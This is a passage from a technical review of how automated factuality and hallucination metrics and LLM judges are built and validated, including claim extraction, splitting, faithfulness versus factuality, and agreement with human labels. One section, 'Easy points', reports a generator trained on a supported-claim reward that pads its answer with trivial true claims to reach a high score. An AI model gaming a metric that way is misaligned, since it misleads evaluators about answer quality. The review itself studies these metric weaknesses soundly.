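Song and colleagues point out that DeepMind tested SAFE only on FActScore's biography data. According to Min and colleagues, the freelancers who labelled that data had listed fact-checking as a skill and earned $15 to $25 an hour, so "crowd worker" somewhat understates their expertise. A more serious problem with the comparison is that they checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If a claim is supported elsewhere on the web but not on Wikipedia, the annotator should mark it "not supported" and SAFE should mark it "supported". SAFE's 76 wins out of 100 therefore reflect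 better access to evidence as well as better judgment, and they don't show how it would compare with a person who could also use a search engine.

Zhao and colleagues let annotators use the whole web to check 786 claims from biographies. Three people labelled each claim, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers) of 0.77, and the majority vote counted as the correct answer. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84% of claims and FActScore on 70%. SAFE does have an advantage over FActScore, but it still disagreed with the majority on nearly one claim in six. That makes "superhuman" look like an overstatement, although this test could not have shown a machine outperforming people, because it treats the human majority as correct by definition.

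### Claims that change on the way

If the extraction step produced the wrong claims, even a perfect judge would give wrong scores. Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, and the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 extracted claims by hand, and both marked 24 as not being claims.

An extractor can also produce claims that the generator didn't make. *CAAFC* (2026) gives the example of a sentence saying that the UK government will combine its weekly flu and covid reports from 8 October. Gemma 3 extracted two claims from it. One described the change as something the government had already done, and the other, that "the information was combined together" from that date, isn't in the sentence. According to the paper, its pipeline can't detect this kind of error automatically.

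*MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports that, in 3 of 50 inspected sets of claims, the small model extracting claims from medical answers had added one that was not in the answer. The paper describes these extraction errors as infrequent but the most harmful, and notes that the next stage flags such claims as unsupported. However, in a precision score, that flag lowers the score of the model that wrote the answer, even though it never made the claim.

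Missing context causes more true claims to be judged false than false claims to be judged true. *DnDScore* (2024) compares verdicts on bare claims with verdicts on the same claims after a model has rewritten them to be self-contained. About 19% of the verdicts changed, and most of these, 16% of all verdicts, went from false to true. A metric that skips this step, as FActScore does, will therefore mark many true statements as false only because they lack context, such as who "he" is or which film the claim is about.

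VeriScore's extraction addresses both vague references and uncheckable statements. Three annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. The test somewhat favored VeriScore, because Song and colleagues told the annotators to prefer the list with the least uncheckable material and, to save time and money, ran SAFE without the relevance check that decides which claims are worth verifying. They had separately found that this check removes some good claims.

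### How finely to split

The same answer can score differently depending on how the extractor splits it into claims. If it keeps "She taught at the University of Oslo and discovered a comet" as one claim, a strict judge rejects the whole sentence, leaving Brandt with three supported claims out of five and lowering her FActScore from 0.67 to 0.60. A lenient judge may make the opposite mistake and accept the whole sentence because the evidence supports the Oslo post, which would raise the score to 0.80. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a model accepts an undivided claim because the evidence supports part of it.

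Splitting an answer into very small claims can distort its score. Song and colleagues show that SAFE splits one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best, and one of the best in the world. If the statement is true, it counts four times, and if only the last part is false, three of the four claims still pass. *MedScore* (2025) also warns that repeated claims can push a score up or down. In the medical answers that *MedRAGChecker* examined, 12 of the 50 sets split one fact into redundant pieces.

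Ragas lets the tester set how finely it splits sentences ("atomicity") and how many details it keeps ("coverage"). With both on high, it splits a sentence about Charles Babbage into four claims: that he was an English mathematician, a philosopher, an inventor and a mechanical engineer. With both on low, it leaves out philosopher and mechanical engineer. An answer that wrongly called him a philosopher might lose points on the high settings but not on the low ones, so two Ragas scores are comparable only if the settings match.

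*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) proposes a way to check the details of a statement separately without losing their context. For example, an answer might say that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If this is checked as one claim, all of it fails when only the year is wrong, but splitting it leaves "France has a population of 64.5 million" without the conditions that make it true. TriQua stores a core statement with the date and the exclusion attached as qualifiers. The judge receives them together but marks which part is wrong, and the score counts each part separately and excludes duplicates.

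On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human FActScores, TriQua's average error with its main judge was 0.082, slightly lower than 0.090 for VeriScore and 0.085 for RefChecker, which splits text into simple subject-relation-object statements. The test also favors methods that split text more finely, because the human scores count single pieces of information. TriQua was still typically off by about eight percentage points on an individual biography, while FActScore reported errors of under two points for averages over many biographies.

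Whether splitting helps depends on the task. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026), Ragas tracked deliberately inserted errors more closely than single-prompt judges did. However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes the evidence as mixed because the noise from splitting can outweigh the gain in accuracy. The survey found no criterion that guarantees the pieces preserve the truth of the original claim.

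### Missing evidence counted as error

All three formulas treat a claim without support the same as a false one. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. So only about one in 16 of the claims without support was contradicted. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category.

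How many of these claims are true depends on the subject and the evidence. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that three were true, including one about a memoir that Wikipedia didn't mention. This suggests the problem is modest, but the sample was small. Amatya and colleagues found a much larger effect when they replaced web search with passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every training method that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

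The judge's mistakes can also lower the score. In the sample of 300 claims, where the two annotators agreed, VeriScore's verdict was correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. VeriScore gave the untrained Llama model a precision of 0.35 on biographies. If the same error rates applied there, the corrected figure would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.57. This is only a rough illustration, since the sample mixed different kinds of answers and the annotators agreed on just 78% of it. But it suggests that a low VeriScore may be due in good part to the metric.

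BAFE, a metric from Zhao and colleagues, first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to be self-contained and runs a single Google search. It agreed with the annotators on 89% of the 786 claims, five points more than SAFE, at about a seventh of the cost. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the gain to Wikipedia's fuller context, and suspect that SAFE's repeated searches mostly return duplicates and distracting snippets. Because BAFE only rechecks claims that the Wikipedia page doesn't support, it can't correct a false claim that passed the first check.

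### Easy points

True but trivial claims raise a score. If the extractor adds "Bergen is a place", "Oslo has a university" and "Elsa Brandt was a person", her FActScore rises from 0.67 to 0.78. Her SAFE score rises from 0.71 to 0.94, because the additions also bring the number of supported facts up to the target of eight. SAFE's relevance check exists partly to prevent this, but FActScore's automated version has no such check. Even its human annotators accepted "ASAP is a TV show" as a supported fact in a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia.

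Generators themselves can also fill an answer with easy claims. In an example from Amatya and colleagues, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez says that it has no information about him, explains what garden designers do and names a few famous ones. One of the training methods used a reward based on the share of supported claims, and this reply earned 0.93. About two fifths of the biographies from models that wrote long answers contained at least one supported but irrelevant claim.

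A pipeline can filter out irrelevant claims, but filters make mistakes. When Amatya and colleagues added one, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other factual questions. According to their annotators, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so part of the drop came from claims that should have been kept. Zhao and colleagues left the relevance check out of BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. Their main experiments used GPT-4o, though, and a small model may be more likely to go off topic when it has little information about an obscure person.

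F1@K also depends on which generators are being compared, because VeriScore sets K from all of their answers. Adding a generator that writes longer answers can therefore lower every generator's score. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of generators could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. In one case, adding a single model raised K for biographies from 20 to 23, and the only statistically significant gain in F1@K from any of the five training methods disappeared.

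*Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes replacing the target number with a list of facts. Its pipeline retrieves documents about the question, extracts the facts that a good answer should contain, and measures how many of them the answer covers, accounting for their importance. Padding an answer with trivia would no longer improve its recall, and leaving out Brandt's observatory would lower it. But the list comes from another round of retrieval and extraction, so it can have the same gaps and distortions as the claims it is supposed to check.

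## Does the metric detect false statements or merely unsupported ones?

A judge may flag a statement because it is false or only because the reference answer doesn't mention it. The label is the same in both cases, so a tester can't tell from the label which reason applied. Valjakka and colleagues measured how much this matters when the reference answers are short and the tester wants to know whether the generator's statements are true.

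### Two criteria and four cases

Let a be the generator's answer and R the reference answer. Valjakka and colleagues define two labels, in which 1 means a hallucination and 0 means none:

y_faith = 1 if a contains any claim that R does not support

y_fact = 1 if a contains any claim that R contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim that is untrue

A specific claim gives something like a name, date, number or place. The researchers compare the two labels on four kinds of answer. With the question about the capital of France and the reference answer "Paris", they come out like this:

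| Kind of answer | Example | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, nothing added | "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with a false detail | "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with a true detail | "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

The labels differ only in the last row. If the reference answer is true, it cannot support a false claim, so y_faith flags everything that y_fact flags. A judge that applied y_faith perfectly would therefore catch every false statement, and its only errors relative to y_fact would be false positives, caused by true additions or by padding too vague to be false.

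Neither label measures whether the answer is useful. "I am not sure" gets 0 under y_fact because it asserts nothing false.

### Seven judges and three prompts

The researchers took 300 questions from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, first comparing each with the reference answer and then looking up any details the reference did not settle. The annotator judged that 401 answers contained a hallucination. A second person also labelled 300 of the answers. Agreement between the two (kappa) was 0.81 overall, with 0.83 for HotpotQA and 0.80 for TriviaQA but 0.69 for TruthfulQA.

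Seven judges then labelled the answers with three prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support, and the judge must not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference answer does not count as a contradiction, and the judge answers a series of yes-or-no questions. The third prompt adds rules for special cases, such as a reference answer of "unknown", but it did not consistently improve on the second.

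The table adds up the errors over the three generators for the first two prompts.

| Judge | False positives (of 499), faithfulness prompt | False positives, factual-correctness prompt | Missed hallucinations (of 401), faithfulness prompt | Missed hallucinations, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 58 | 15 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 65 | 50 | 90 |
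| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 | 43 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 95 | 48 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 51 | 61 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 26 | 108 | 260 |

GPT-5.4's verdicts changed most between the two prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged all 153 Mistral-7B answers that contained a hallucination, but also 144 of the 147 that the annotator had judged correct, so its agreement with the annotator was barely above chance (kappa 0.021). With the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 147, and kappa rose to 0.619.

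Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, with kappas from 0.69 to 0.74 on the first prompt and from 0.71 to 0.76 on the second. Valjakka and colleagues did not find out why two leading models treated the same instruction so differently. Read literally, the faithfulness prompt requires a judge to flag every unsupported addition, so GPT-5.4 arguably followed it better. Its 381 false positives are errors only if the test is meant to measure whether statements are true.

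All seven judges missed more hallucinations after the switch from the faithfulness criterion to the factual one. The faithfulness criterion lets a judge flag a false detail simply because it is absent from the reference answer, whereas the factual criterion requires the judge to identify the detail as false. GPT-5.4 still improved overall, with 43 more missed hallucinations but 305 fewer false alarms. Llama-3-8B went from raising too many false alarms to missing most of the errors, including 117 of the 153 hallucinations by Mistral-7B. It had applied the same rules correctly to six simple test cases, so it could apparently interpret them but not apply them reliably to real answers.

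### Is it the criterion or the length of the prompt?

The factual-correctness prompt is much longer than the faithfulness prompt, and the extra detail alone might have improved the verdicts. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote two more prompts for GPT-5-mini. One gives the faithfulness criterion with a full set of decision steps. The other shortens the factual criterion to a brief definition, which includes the sentence "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." GPT-5-mini then judged all 900 answers again with each of the four prompts.

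| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision steps |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | kappa 0.41, 53% of correct answers flagged | kappa 0.31, 64% flagged |
| Factual correctness | kappa 0.71, 12% flagged | kappa 0.74, 11% flagged |

Changing the criterion changed about a third of the labels, with both short and long prompts. Adding decision steps to the factual-correctness prompt changed only 4%, and adding them to the faithfulness prompt lowered agreement. If the extra detail had caused the original improvement, it should have helped the faithfulness prompt too. The prompts also differ in that only the faithfulness ones forbid outside knowledge. This is hard to separate from the criterion, because a judge needs outside knowledge to tell a true addition from a false one.

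In a second control, the researchers kept the faithfulness prompt but shortened the answers. They took 140 answers that both annotators had labelled correct and asked another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete everything except the core answer, without rewording what remained. People checked the results and rejected two. The average length of the other 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

One of these answers named *The Catcher in the Rye* as J. D. Salinger's most famous novel, then gave its year of publication and described its plot. GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer but accepted the core answer alone. Over all 138 pairs, the false positive rate fell from 52.9% for full answers to 23.2% for core answers. The verdict changed from flagged to accepted in 45 pairs and from accepted to flagged in four.

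Answer length may explain part of this drop, because judges generally agree with people more often on short answers, and the researchers did not repeat the test with the factual-correctness prompt. However, with that prompt GPT-5-mini flagged only about 11% of correct full-length answers, so length is unlikely to explain a 30-point fall. GPT-5-mini still flagged 32 answers, which suggests that additions are not the only cause of false positives. But some of those answers may still have contained additions, because the people who checked them looked only at whether the core answer had survived.

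### Older metrics fail in opposite directions

The entailment model raised 468 false alarms but missed only 6 of 401 hallucinations, as one would expect of a very strict faithfulness judge. Even at 0.01, the threshold that best fitted the human labels, its kappa was only 0.22 to 0.40.

ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations instead, because its tuned cut-off was so low. If the reference answer is "Paris" and an answer of n words contains it once, the score is 2 / (n + 1). With a cut-off of 0.07, any answer of up to 27 words passes if it contains "Paris", whatever the other words are. No threshold on word overlap can separate true additions from false ones, because neither kind overlaps with the reference answer, so a cut-off low enough to accept the true ones also accepts the false ones.

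### How far the result carries

All the questions were in English and had short reference answers, and all three generators were small models from 2024. The study did not include a stronger generator, which might add more true details and make the mismatch worse. A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them in TruthfulQA. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5-mini's kappa was 0.53 on these answers and 0.80 on complete ones. Switching to that prompt still helped on both groups.

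One person supplied all the labels used in the main comparison, and the researchers didn't record how often that person had to consult outside sources. The factual-correctness prompt also closely follows the annotators' instructions, so some of its higher agreement with the labels was to be expected. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, and the faithfulness prompt might well have agreed better with such labels. The experiment is best read as evidence that the choice of definition matters a great deal.

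Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found a similar bias in answers from other systems, including GPT-4 and New Bing. The labels in the dataset they used are based on agreement with reference answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are factually incorrect. On an earlier set of 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge using reference answers was too strict 66 times and too lenient 5 times. Unlike in the Paris example, most of the strict errors occurred because the generator gave a valid answer that was missing from the list of reference answers.

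Feng and colleagues built a grader that accepts answers matching a reference answer and checks the rest against a factual note drawn from Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 1, this grader took an average of 0.08 points off correct answers, compared with 0.20 for the yes-or-no judge, and gave incorrect answers an average of 0.07 points, compared with 0.03. As with the switch of prompts, fewer false alarms came with more leniency towards errors, but here the gain was clearly larger than the loss.

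### Names that do not match the criterion

A metric's name doesn't reliably show what it measures. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses a prompt that calls the judge an "extremely strict factuality judge" but also tells it to flag unsupported claims, unverifiable statements, vague reasoning and missing critical facts. A true answer that omits critical facts therefore gets the same label as an invented one. The judge receives only the question and the answer, so it isn't clear what would count as support.

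The judge that Cherif tested has the opposite mismatch. It produces a "faithfulness" score, but its prompt includes instructions to assess claims against both the context and general knowledge. A true claim that appears nowhere in the context could therefore pass, although a strict faithfulness metric should reject it.

Even metrics meant to detect false statements can differ on whether a false detail in a correct answer counts as a hallucination. In *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, annotators label such an answer "no hallucination" and mark the inaccurate part separately. Feng and colleagues penalise only false statements about what the question asked. Under both rules, the answer "Paris, founded in 1887" would probably pass, but Valjakka and colleagues give it a 1. *HalluScore* also uses "faithfulness hallucination" in yet another sense, to mean an answer that misinterprets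 the question.

### When support is the right thing to measure

Faithfulness is often the right target when a generator summarises a document or answers from retrieved passages, and Valjakka and colleagues do not argue against it in general. A person who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, and an addition can mislead even if it is true. For example, if a summary of a patient's record adds the correct usual dose of a drug, a doctor could mistake it for the dose that this patient receives.

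Faithfulness is also easier to check for the judge, which needs no knowledge of the subject. This matters for a contract or an internal report whose facts appear in neither training data nor search results.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports no consensus on whether summaries may contain true information from outside the source document. It argues that they may, if the added information improves the summary and the summary is factual given the document and relevant background knowledge. That is reasonable for a summary of a news story, where a reader may welcome a politician's full title, but much less so for a summary of a patient's record.

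One solution is to record separately whether a statement is unsupported and whether it is false. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) first checks whether a name or other entity in a summary can be inferred from the source and, if it can't, whether it is factually correct. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, similarly give annotators a "benign" label for unsupported additions that a reader would accept because of world knowledge, common sense or logic. Among the difficult summaries they collected, benign additions were the most serious problem in 21% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so counting them as hallucinations can change how a model compares with others. However, annotators often disagreed about which additions were benign.

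### When the source is wrong

When the source contains an error, as with the newspaper's wrong album title, a statement can be true but unsupported, or supported but false. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators short data records, some true and some with the facts swapped, and told them to write sentences using only those records. One altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but unfaithful to the record.

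Such corrections seem to have been uncommon. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge Kimi K3 rated texts based on false records only 0.05 points less faithful than texts based on true ones. Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, put the gap at 0.18. Human ratings of 648 texts suggest that even the smaller gap may partly reflect a bias in the judge. Kimi was supposed to ignore whether the records were true, but its scores were 0.35 points higher than people's when they were true and only 0.16 higher when they were false. That difference of 0.19 points is nearly four times the 0.05-point effect that Kochelka and colleagues were trying to measure.

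Some judges follow a false reference answer much less closely. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong ones and tested 13 judges. For a question about a goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper or someone unconnected with football. The judges' task was to accept answers that matched the new reference and reject the original ones.

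When randomly chosen answers replaced the reference answers to science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. Many judges rejected answers that plainly matched the reference they had been given. Accuracy barely fell when the replacement matched the judge's own answer, which suggests that the judges relied on memory rather than had trouble with the instructions. Detailed instructions, examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

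Lee and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of current judges, but their results differ widely between models. On the same questions, GPT-5 fell only 2.3 points, from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers fell 14 points, while the version without reasoning fell 49. Newer reasoning models may therefore follow the reference answer much better, at least when it is one short name or term.

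A judge that relies on its memory can mark a true answer as correct even when the reference answer is wrong, which may help a tester who cares about truth. But it can also reject a correct, recent answer if its memory is out of date. The formal definition of y_fact doesn't resolve this, because its first condition counts any claim that the reference answer contradicts as a hallucination. A true answer therefore gets a 1 when the reference answer is wrong. The table of four cases also omits an answer that repeats an error in the reference answer, which gets 0 for y_faith but 1 for y_fact if the judge detects the error.

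*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu et al.) argues that every definition should specify the body of facts that defines truth for the task, which part of it the generator could see, and a "conflict policy", a rule for what counts as true when sources disagree. In the Battle of White Mountain example, the tester would have to state in advance whether the record or history takes priority. A prompt that defines hallucination as "false or unsupported" leaves that decision to the judge.

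### Claims that nobody can check

Suppose an answer about the imaginary astronomer Elsa Brandt says that she kept a diary and later burned it. No document mentions the diary, and none rules it out. The claim fails the faithfulness criterion but passes the factual one, because nobody can show that it is untrue. A generator could therefore invent private details and still do well on a metric that counts only proven falsehoods.

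Claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes can be very common. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and used a smaller model to check claims from them. Where Wikipedia had an article on the subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and had insufficient evidence for the other 30.5%. The same verdicts could give a claim-level hallucination rate of about 1% if only refuted claims count, or about 32% if every unsupported claim does.

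The choice also changes what "precision" means. Saeed and Razniewski call the share of supported claims, which is FActScore's formula, the "true rate" and reserve "precision" for a different one:

precision = supported claims / (supported claims + refuted claims)

With the overall shares above, this would be 68.4 / (68.4 + 1.2), or about 98%. Neither 68% nor 98% is the share of true claims, because some of the claims without enough evidence are probably true and others are probably invented.

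Reporting all three shares (supported, refuted and without enough evidence) avoids having to choose and shows readers how much depends on missing evidence. But it requires a judge that can distinguish refuted claims from those without enough evidence, which was the harder part for the judge in *LLMpedia*. A person checked 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and found that only 24 of the 99 claims were refuted.

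## How closely do the verdicts match human judgments?

Published agreement between prompted judges and people ranges from barely better than chance to almost perfect. Much of this range comes from differences between the tests. People labelled summaries, chat replies or one-line answers, depending on the study, for either faithfulness or factual correctness, and some researchers deliberately chose texts that are hard to judge. Many studies report balanced accuracy, which gives hallucinations and correct texts equal weight.

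### The first tests, in 2023

The balanced accuracy that Luo and colleagues measured for ChatGPT doesn't show that its errors were one-sided. On five of their six collections of summaries, ChatGPT with the step-by-step prompt accepted more than 95% of the faithful summaries but also accepted many of the unfaithful ones. On one of the five, its balanced accuracy was 61.4%, which means it caught fewer than 28% of the unfaithful summaries. Luo and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT relied too much on similar wording. In one case, an article reported that customers on welfare payments made up half of a rental company's income. ChatGPT accepted a summary that left out "half of".

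Given that summary alongside a faithful one, ChatGPT chose the faithful one and explained what was missing from the other. Across 373 such pairs, it chose correctly 85.2% of the time, slightly above the 83.9% that people reached in an earlier study. But a tester usually has a single summary to check, not a pair in which exactly one is known to be wrong.

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) contains 35,000 examples that many later studies use to test judges. People labelled only 5,000 of them. For the other 30,000, Li and colleagues took questions, conversations and news articles from existing datasets and had ChatGPT write a plausible but false version of each correct answer, reply or summary. For each one, ChatGPT wrote two false versions in different ways and chose the more convincing one. The labels for these examples therefore depend on where the text came from, with the original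 counted as correct and ChatGPT's version as a hallucination.

ChatGPT was poor at recognising these inventions, classifying 62.6% of the answers and 58.5% of the summaries correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. On the 5,000 human-labelled examples, which are ChatGPT's own responses to general requests, it reached 79.4%. People had found hallucinations in only 977 of these, so always answering "no hallucination" would have scored 80.5%, a figure that none of the 11 models tested beat.

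The artificial examples can also be too easy, for reasons unrelated to truth. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested simple detectors on HaluEval and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random hallucination a higher score than a random correct text. ROUGE-L reached 0.817 on the question-answering part, but only because they reversed the usual scoring and counted more word overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination. Word overlap doesn't measure truth, so this result probably reflects how ChatGPT wrote the false answers. Its instructions allowed them to be about five words longer than the right answer, and a longer answer can share more words with the source. On HaluEval's summaries, the same measure scored 0.563, which is close to guessing.

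For *FELM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected responses from language models and labelled their factual correctness in detail, so that automatic judges could be tested on errors the models had made themselves. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) includes a smaller test of this kind, in which GPT-4 and crowd workers looked for factual errors in 100 long answers. They agreed on 61% of the answers, but GPT-4 found errors in about half, so chance would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa is only about 0.22. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77% of them, so the low agreement in this test was due more to the crowd workers' mistakes than to GPT-4's.

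### Six kinds of metric on the same data

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six groups of metrics: word overlap, embedding similarity, trained evaluators from the UniEval toolkit, the question-answering metric Q², classifiers, and a combination of several metrics. The classifiers were Critic, an entailment model trained on conversations, and a prompted judge. The paper calls the judge "GPT-4", but its appendix identifies it as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

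The comparison with labels used five sets of texts. Three come from Begin, in which people labelled whether chat replies from older generators, such as GPT-2 and T5, stayed true to a given passage. For these sets, the judge chose among five options and flagged a reply if it contradicted the passage or added anything to it, so the comparison tested how well it detected unfaithfulness to the passage. The other two sets are the dialogue and question-answering parts of HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues describe all five sets as human annotations, but ChatGPT produced the hallucinations in the HaluEval sets, and the labels there follow from how each text was produced.

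The table gives the weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and correct texts, weighted by how common each is. Random guessing scores between 0.50 and 0.56.

| Data | Origin of the labels | GPT-4o-mini judge | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU | People | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | People | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | People | 0.77 | 0.83 |
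| HaluEval dialogue | Construction by ChatGPT | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| HaluEval question answering | Construction by ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.67 |

On the three sets with human labels, Critic averages 0.78 and the prompted judge 0.77. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the judge is the most reliable metric overall, but its lead comes entirely from HaluEval, where Critic does no better than guessing. Since Critic had been trained on conversations like those in Begin, this is good evidence that a prompted judge handles an unfamiliar task better, though not that it agrees better with people.

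Kulkarni and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve for metrics that give a score instead of a label. These results can't be compared directly with weighted F1. UniEval's consistency score averaged 0.50, no better than chance. Embedding similarity to the passage averaged 0.65, Q² 0.68 and the combination of metrics 0.72. The combination's results varied widely, with 0.96 on one Begin set and 0.42 on HaluEval dialogue.

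The metrics also correlated weakly with each other, and on Begin the UniEval score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge's verdicts. Some of the agreement between metrics was what Kulkarni and colleagues call a "mirage" of success. On two of the Begin sets, UniEval's consistency score and embedding similarity were right about mostly the same replies, but only because both flagged every reply as a hallucination and most of the replies were hallucinations.

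### A judge and ROUGE on 200 answers

*The Illusion of Progress* compares GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with human labels on short factual answers. Mistral-7B answered questions that people had typed into Google, and three annotators labelled 200 of the answers as correct, incorrect or a refusal, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.799. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against a reference answer, with four worked examples in the prompt. Both the human labels and the verdicts counted refusals as hallucinations, so they measured whether Mistral-7B had answered correctly, which is slightly different from whether it had said anything false.

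Janiak and colleagues publish only rates, but the counts below reproduce all of them.

| | Hallucinations caught (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

The judge and ROUGE-L caught the same number of hallucinations. They differed in false alarms, since ROUGE-L rejected 100 of the 130 correct answers.

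The paper describes ROUGE's weakness inconsistently. One paragraph correctly attributes it to low precision, but the next refers to "high precision" and missed errors. The second description would fit if "positive" meant a correct answer, as it does in an appendix. But the published rates treat a hallucination as the positive class, so ROUGE's problem in this sample was too many false alarms.

The sample favours cases where ROUGE-L and the judge conflict, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary answers. In every conflict, one of the two methods must disagree with the human label, so a sample with many conflicts makes at least one method look worse than usual. The judge also flagged 91 of the 200 sampled answers (46%), compared with more than 60% of Mistral's answers in the full dataset. Comparing the two methods' rates is more informative than looking at either rate alone.

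The difference matters because researchers use such labels to test other hallucination detectors. Across all of Mistral's answers, answer length predicted ROUGE's labels with an AUC of 0.934, but the judge's labels with only 0.634. A detector that mostly measured length would have looked excellent in a study that relied on ROUGE. Perplexity, which is higher when the generator assigned less probability to its own words, had an AUC of 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. As a share of the higher score, the drop is 31%.

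### Summaries on which detectors disagree

To make FaithBench difficult, Bao and colleagues ran five detectors, including prompted GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on summaries by ten generators and kept the articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every passage in the summaries that the article did not support. The benchmark has 660 summaries of 66 articles, and its labels measure faithfulness to the source article.

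No detector did much better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was below chance at 44.9%. Scores were low partly because the summaries were selected for disagreement among five detectors. Whenever two detectors disagree, one of them is wrong, so those five were bound to make many errors. GPT-4-Turbo was not one of the five, but it probably misjudges many of the same summaries as GPT-4o. These scores reflect performance on the hardest cases and can't be taken as the judges' usual accuracy.

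People also found these summaries hard to judge. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which is like kappa but allows for several annotators), was 0.75 when only clearly faithful summaries and clear, unwelcome hallucinations counted. It fell to 0.58 with a separate category for questionable cases. Both figures come from a second round, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements.

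In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) retested judges on FaithBench, but they left out the questionable and benign cases and used the majority label instead of the most severe one. GPT-4o's score rose from 56.3% to 62.5% with the same prompt as before. The best judge given no examples in its prompt was OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which scored 68.8% with a different prompt.

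Their own method, FaithJudge, shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in each. With this method, o3-mini rose to 84.0%, catching 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagging 27 of 203 faithful summaries. The examples may help partly because different generators often make the same mistake about an article, so the judge has already seen it marked. Even the small Qwen-2.5-7B rose from at most 57.9% to 71.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed at about 61%.

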